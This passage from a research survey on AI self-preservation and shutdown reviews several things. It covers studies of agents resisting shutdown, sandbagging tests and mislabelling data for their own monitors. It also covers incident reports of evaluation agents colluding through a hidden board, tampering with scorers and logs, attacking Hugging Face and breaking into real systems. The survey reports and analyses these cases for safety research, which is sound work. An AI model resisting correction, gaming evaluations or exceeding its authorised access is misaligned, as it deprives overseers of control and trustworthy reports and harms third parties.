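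The clearest evidence that an agent's own fate can affect its decisions comes from a November 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 15 models and 6,944 episodes. In each episode, a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or hand its work to a replacement. The agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of episodes. The researchers also built pairs of scenarios that involved the same decision but differed in who or what it affected.

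| Decision | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Label transcripts for a deception detector | It will monitor the agent: 21% mislabel | It will monitor another agent or a person: 7% |
| Take a knowledge test | A high score leads to replacement and deletion: 24% fail on purpose | The score has no such consequence: 5% |
| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | The memory holds a clinic's only copy of some notes: 54% resist | It does not: 10% |
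| Carry out a cost cut | It removes an ordinary tool: 64% resist | It removes the agent: 51% |

In the first two rows, agents behaved worse when the consequences fell on them. In the last two, they resisted at least as strongly for the sake of something else. The reasons they gave followed a similar pattern. When agents faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, they cited their own fate in 3% of episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%.

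The form of a test, like the wording of a request, can change how a model appears to behave. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in this study, at 64%, but its non-compliance rate in *ShutdownMod* was at most 1.1% with the signature check and 6.7% without it. In *ShutdownMod* it received a direct order, whereas in this study a person left the decision to the agent. The definition is also broad enough to include cases where the agent handed the decision back to the person, which could be reasonable caution. These made up 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases.

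The default outcome also affected how often agents prevented the change. They prevented it in 82% of the cases that counted as self-preservation when they had to carry out the change themselves, but in fewer than half when it would happen unless they intervened. In 35% of all self-preservation cases, agents promised to take the required step but never did, so a test based only on what they said would have missed these failures.

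Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model answered once as the existing system and once as its replacement. In more than 40% of scenarios, most models favoured whichever system they were assigned, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5%. The prompt determined which system was the "self", since the same weights produced the answers for both roles. Telling one version of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement reduced its rate from 77% to 32%. The models only stated recommendations and had no opportunity to act on them.

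Even a carefully controlled change to a prompt can be hard to interpret. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a test in which DeepSeek R1 scored badly on arithmetic about 60% of the time after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. This could have been self-preservation, or the model could have read the instructions as asking for a low score. Two rewritten versions of the prompt cut the rate to 6.5% and 4.2%, but they also made the threat less prominent, so they may have weakened a motive as well as removing a misunderstanding. *Why Did My Model Do That?* recommends experiments of this kind but warns that it can be unclear what a prompt change has altered.

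The clarified shutdown instructions raise the same problem. Telling the model to prioritize shutdown removes an ambiguity but also gives it a stronger order, so a model would become more compliant whether it had been confused or had a weak preference for staying on.

### What the theorems predicted

Thorstad gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe. The task involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions could remove the effect.

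The second reason is weaker now that later tests have found some resistance in many models and tasks. The third applies only when the prompt tells models to allow shutdown, since three models resisted in most runs without that instruction. The fourth holds only partly, because in *ShutdownMod* Qwen failed to comply in 5.4% of the SWE-chat trials in which it had confirmed that a clear order was genuine. The first reason still mostly holds. Some of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios involve danger to people, such as a hospital agent that must report its own faulty dose checks, but none of these experiments tests what an agent would do when continuing would cause a catastrophe.

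The theorems do not predict a resistance rate for any particular model. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding Off is optimal for most reward functions, and Thornley proved that agents meeting certain conditions will often try to influence a shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Developers trained all the models in these tests to follow instructions, and each model received its task in the prompt, so the tests do not sample reward functions at random. An average non-compliance rate of 3.6% therefore does not refute the first theorem, nor would a rate of 88% confirm it.

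The experiments support the reasoning behind the theorems in one respect, because models interfered more when interference helped them finish a task. They do not show whether models would do the same for goals acquired in training, which is the question Krakovna and Kramar's model addresses. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only goals given in the prompt, and suggest repeating the tests on models deliberately trained to have misaligned goals.

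## Observations of deployed agents

In the shutdown tests, researchers designed the situation and placed one agent in it. Agents in everyday use run in larger systems, often alongside other agents, and nobody supplies a list of their states and actions. To apply the model to such a system, an observer must first decide which parts of it are the agent.

### The parts of a deployed agent

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) study agents that each have a model (the weights), a role described in their instructions, a set of tools, connections to other agents and sometimes an initial task. When an event such as a message arrives, the harness runs the model until the model ends its turn. An agent may keep notes that outlast its context. Many copies of the same weights may run at once, and developers replace the weights from time to time.

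"The policy" could refer to any of three parts of this system.

| What counts as the policy | What counts as an action | What belongs to the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and sampling settings | A token | Harness, notes, tools, other copies |
| The weights and the harness | A tool call or message that the harness lets through | Notes, tools, other copies |
| All the copies, with their harness and shared notes | A change to something outside the group | Users and outside computers |

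OpenAI offers a mode in which a second model reviews risky tool calls and can block them. Suppose an agent proposes a forbidden command in 5% of its turns and the reviewer blocks 90% of these. If the policy is only the model's weights, the agent attempts a forbidden command in 5% of turns, and the reviewer makes the decision process a modified-action MDP like those of Langlois and Everitt. If the policy includes the reviewer, the agent issues a forbidden command in only 0.5% of turns.

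How we classify notes and weight updates also depends on what we count as the agent. Writing a note is an action if notes are part of the environment, but a change to memory if they are part of the agent. Updating the weights creates a new policy under the first definition, but it could be called learning if the agent is the whole long-running service.

Changing the harness can affect an agent's behaviour as much as changing the model. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3% by using a harness that kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old text. The original harness had discarded the reasoning after every action and eventually dropped old actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's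 production harness and system prompt can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during a security test. A safety result obtained in one harness may therefore not hold for the same weights in another.

Suppose two parallel copies of an agent must each choose one of two servers, and succeed only if they choose different ones. With the same weights and the same context, they have the same action probabilities. Any deterministic policy makes them choose the same server every time, and the best they can do is choose at random with equal probability, which succeeds half the time. If the harness numbers them 1 and 2, they can succeed every time.

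*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a similar effect in groups of nine agents choosing between services. A group could complete eight requests, but if all nine agents chose independently with the same probabilities, it would complete at most 7.40 on average. With two of the models, groups wasted less capacity when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one, although the researchers used the same numbers overall in both conditions.

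### What shutdown means in practice

Few of the things people call shutdown are absorbing in the formal sense.

| What stops | What remains | Is it absorbing? |
|---|---|---|
| One call to the model | The context and the harness | No, the harness can call again |
| One session | Notes, files, weights and other copies | Only if nobody resumes it |
| All running copies | The weights | No, the developer can restart them |
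| Public access to a model | The stored weights | No, the developer can restore access |
| Every copy of the weights | Records and successor models | Yes, as far as those weights are concerned |

Sometimes the harness makes the end of a session final. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a clinic in which the harness retired any agent that gave five empty replies in a row. When agents could not message one another, the harness retired at least one GPT-5.6-terra agent in 118 of 120 runs, and 75 later calls to retired agents went unanswered. The environment switched these agents off if the policy is only the weights, but they switched themselves off under their own rule if the policy includes the harness.

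To stop every copy of an agent, operators must find them all. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) began stopping the evaluation soon after an alert on July 19. It reported that all workloads for the model family were shut down by July 23, but then found another version still running and stopped it on July 29. If responders have 1,200 processes to find and independently overlook each with probability 0.001, they find them all only about 30% of the time. OpenAI also locked the weights away, but it allows restarts case by case, so this shutdown was not an absorbing state.

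Retirement is more deliberate. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, according to its *Model deprecations*. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record their preferences, without committing to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

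Anthropic gives several reasons for keeping the weights of retired models, including the value of old models to users and researchers and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. Another is that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Keeping the weights makes retirement reversible, and Anthropic hopes to make past models available again.

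The theorems depend on whether shutdown is reversible. In the example with three jobs, the agent had to avoid Off because it could never leave that state. If Off always led back to Start eventually, even after years, an agent that maximised its average reward would lose nothing by switching off once, because a finite delay does not change a long-run average. An agent that discounted the future would still lose from the delay.

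Which kind of stop is final also depends on where the agent's goal is stored. If a user typed the goal into one session and nobody saved it, the goal ends with the session, even if the same weights are running elsewhere. If training put the goal into the weights, other copies can still pursue it after the session ends.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer, so a modeller would have described each agent's run as a separate POMDP.

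The agents did not stay separate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared internal service, leaving over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (Two of the investigators work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.)

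Similar message boards had first appeared during training in May. OpenAI cleared the board in early July when it rebuilt the service, but agents made a new one within days. The old notes were gone, but OpenAI had trained the agents' model while the earlier board existed, and thinks that training had reinforced this kind of communication. Clearing the board did not undo the effects of training on the model's weights.

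The incident also tested the assumption that rewards are a fixed function outside the agent's control. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the "flag", data that serves as proof of success, without solving their tasks. They believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to alter their transcripts, swap the target program or tamper with the grading. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

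In fact, OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the agents could have submitted the flag and passed. An analysis based on the true reward function would have predicted that they would stop there, but their behaviour depended on what they thought the reward function was.

On July 19, agents using a different model built on material that earlier agents had left and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs and with the evaluator. The attempts it observed to alter records of tool use did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors see. If agents can change how an evaluation runs, the scoring is part of the state that their actions affect, as in the theory of embedded agents.

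Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes agents that ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer responded. These agents would have scored well on a test that measured only willingness to stop. Some agents that took such risks thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so they had little reward of their own to lose.

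Most agents kept going, partly because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI describes the unsolved tasks as difficult tasks without a safe exit, and now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. In terms of the three-state machine, OpenAI is trying to make a switch in Work available and worth using.

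The agents also stopped and started one another. One agent paused because it recognised that an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another then posted "GO", which the first agent treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part.

### When other agents adapt

Suppose the stop requests in the three-state machine come from a second agent, a monitor. From the machine's point of view, the monitor's policy $\pi_2$ is part of the transition function:

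$$P_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

The machine's environment is an ordinary MDP if $\pi_2$ is fixed. If the monitor learns, $P_1$ changes over time, so the environment is no longer stationary.

In the version where the machine can block requests permanently, ignoring requests is worth 9.17 and blocking them is worth 9.00 when the monitor makes a request in 10% of working steps, so the machine ignores them. If the monitor notices this and raises its rate to 20%, ignoring is worth only 8.47 and blocking becomes the better choice, even though the machine's rewards and available actions have not changed. A test that ended before the monitor adapted would have missed the blocking.

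A Markov game, the standard multi-agent version of an MDP, has one transition function, $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which depends on every agent's action and stays the same while the agents learn. Each agent has its own reward function. A decentralised POMDP models a team whose agents share one reward but receive separate observations.

These models restore a stationary description, but the best policy for one agent now depends on the others' policies, so "the optimal policy" is not defined for one agent in isolation. Theorists look for an equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy, and a game may have several. The number of joint actions also grows quickly with the number of agents, so nine agents with ten actions each have a billion combinations.

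The modeller must also know which agents can affect one another. A Markov game of ExploitGym would have had to include the unplanned message board in its state.

### Teams compared with single agents

Two sets of controlled experiments compare groups of agents with single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same programming tasks either to one agent or to a group made up of a manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model. In one task, the program had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient.

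No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at \$4,000 each while discharging everyone else at \$500 costs an average of \$1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured how the agents traded lives against money. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

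The second task was to recommend news articles that drew many views but contained little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's behaviour when it worked alone, or in a team on one task, did not reliably predict its behaviour in a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it less often than single agents did. Across models, the single agent caught 24 points more than the team, but only 4 points more after adjusting statistically for these three behaviours. The adjustment is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be, and on the news task the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

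The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the whole system. Reviews and a group chat did not reliably help. Every coder had the same weights as the single agent and could run the finished program, so the difference came from how the team divided the work and what each coder's context contained.

Paliskara and colleagues wrote 77 scenarios in which agents serve users who compete for a shared resource. Either one coordinator served all the users, or each user had a separate agent that could message the others. The researchers usually ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible for the first two settings, and as the rate of successful bookings for the clinic.

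| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent clinic patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, which involved group orders and bookings, the coordinator met one user's specific request about twice as often.

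A coordinator differs from a team in that it is a single agent and has every request in its context. Separate agents often lacked information they had been sent. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94% to 99% of runs, but had it in its context in only 47% to 67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases, 73% succeeded if the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, compared with 46% without the block.

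Missing information explained only some of the failures. In the harder clinic scenarios, the agent in charge had every relevant fact for 57% of the patients that Opus 5's agents failed to book. Better instructions raised the separate agents' overall success rate to 95%, above the coordinator's. Opus 5's clinic agents also did better when they could not message one another.

Agents also shut down each other's work. When they shared a computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Single-agent theorems about shutdown cover whether an agent protects itself, not whether it stops others to free resources.

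### Agents that were wrong about their environment

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the internet connected. In a POMDP, whether the target is real would be part of the hidden state. The opening prompt would have been the same in a closed simulation, so the model could tell the difference only from later observations.

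A rational agent could have learned that the internet was real. If it starts with a 5% belief that this is so and sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely on the real internet, its belief should rise to 98%. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic later showed each tool result from that run to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion from about 1% of them.

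The wrong belief does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic restarted the run just before the model committed to publishing the package and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of responses, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Either it gave little weight to whether the target was real, or it did not act on the belief it wrote down. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet, the model always stopped using that route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated one.

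The model's recent activity also affected its behaviour. A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped it 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time if three turns had followed. Without a reminder, it never stopped. By the later stages of the run, the model had almost stopped answering yes when Anthropic paused it and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. After the harness compressed the context for the second time, the share of yes answers rose to about 40%.

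The other incidents involved different errors. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. It was much less likely to continue when there were clues that it did not have permission. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abort its task and finding no way to do so. An agent can therefore fail to stop because it has no action for stopping, as well as because it is unwilling to stop.

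### What incident reports cannot show

Investigators study incidents because something went wrong, so incidents are not a random sample of what agents do. In July, Anthropic cautioned that its first three cases were isolated and not a controlled comparison, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*.

A rate also needs a suitable denominator. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the four incidents, which comprised seven runs. The rate was therefore about one run in 69 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no comparable opportunity. In a simulation of a similar situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These figures do not establish how often the models would do so in deployment either, because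 the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board, so their data cannot show how these agents differed from the tens of thousands that had not. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI's comparison of solved and unsolved tasks is more informative, because it covers the whole evaluation.

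Researchers can also revise explanations based on what a model wrote. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the cases as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After the rerun experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards continuing, and said it should not have inferred so much from their statements.

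The reruns are controlled experiments, but they start from histories that Anthropic selected for having ended badly. Like the recorded sessions in *ShutdownMod*, the reruns cannot show how often a model would reach such a situation by itself.
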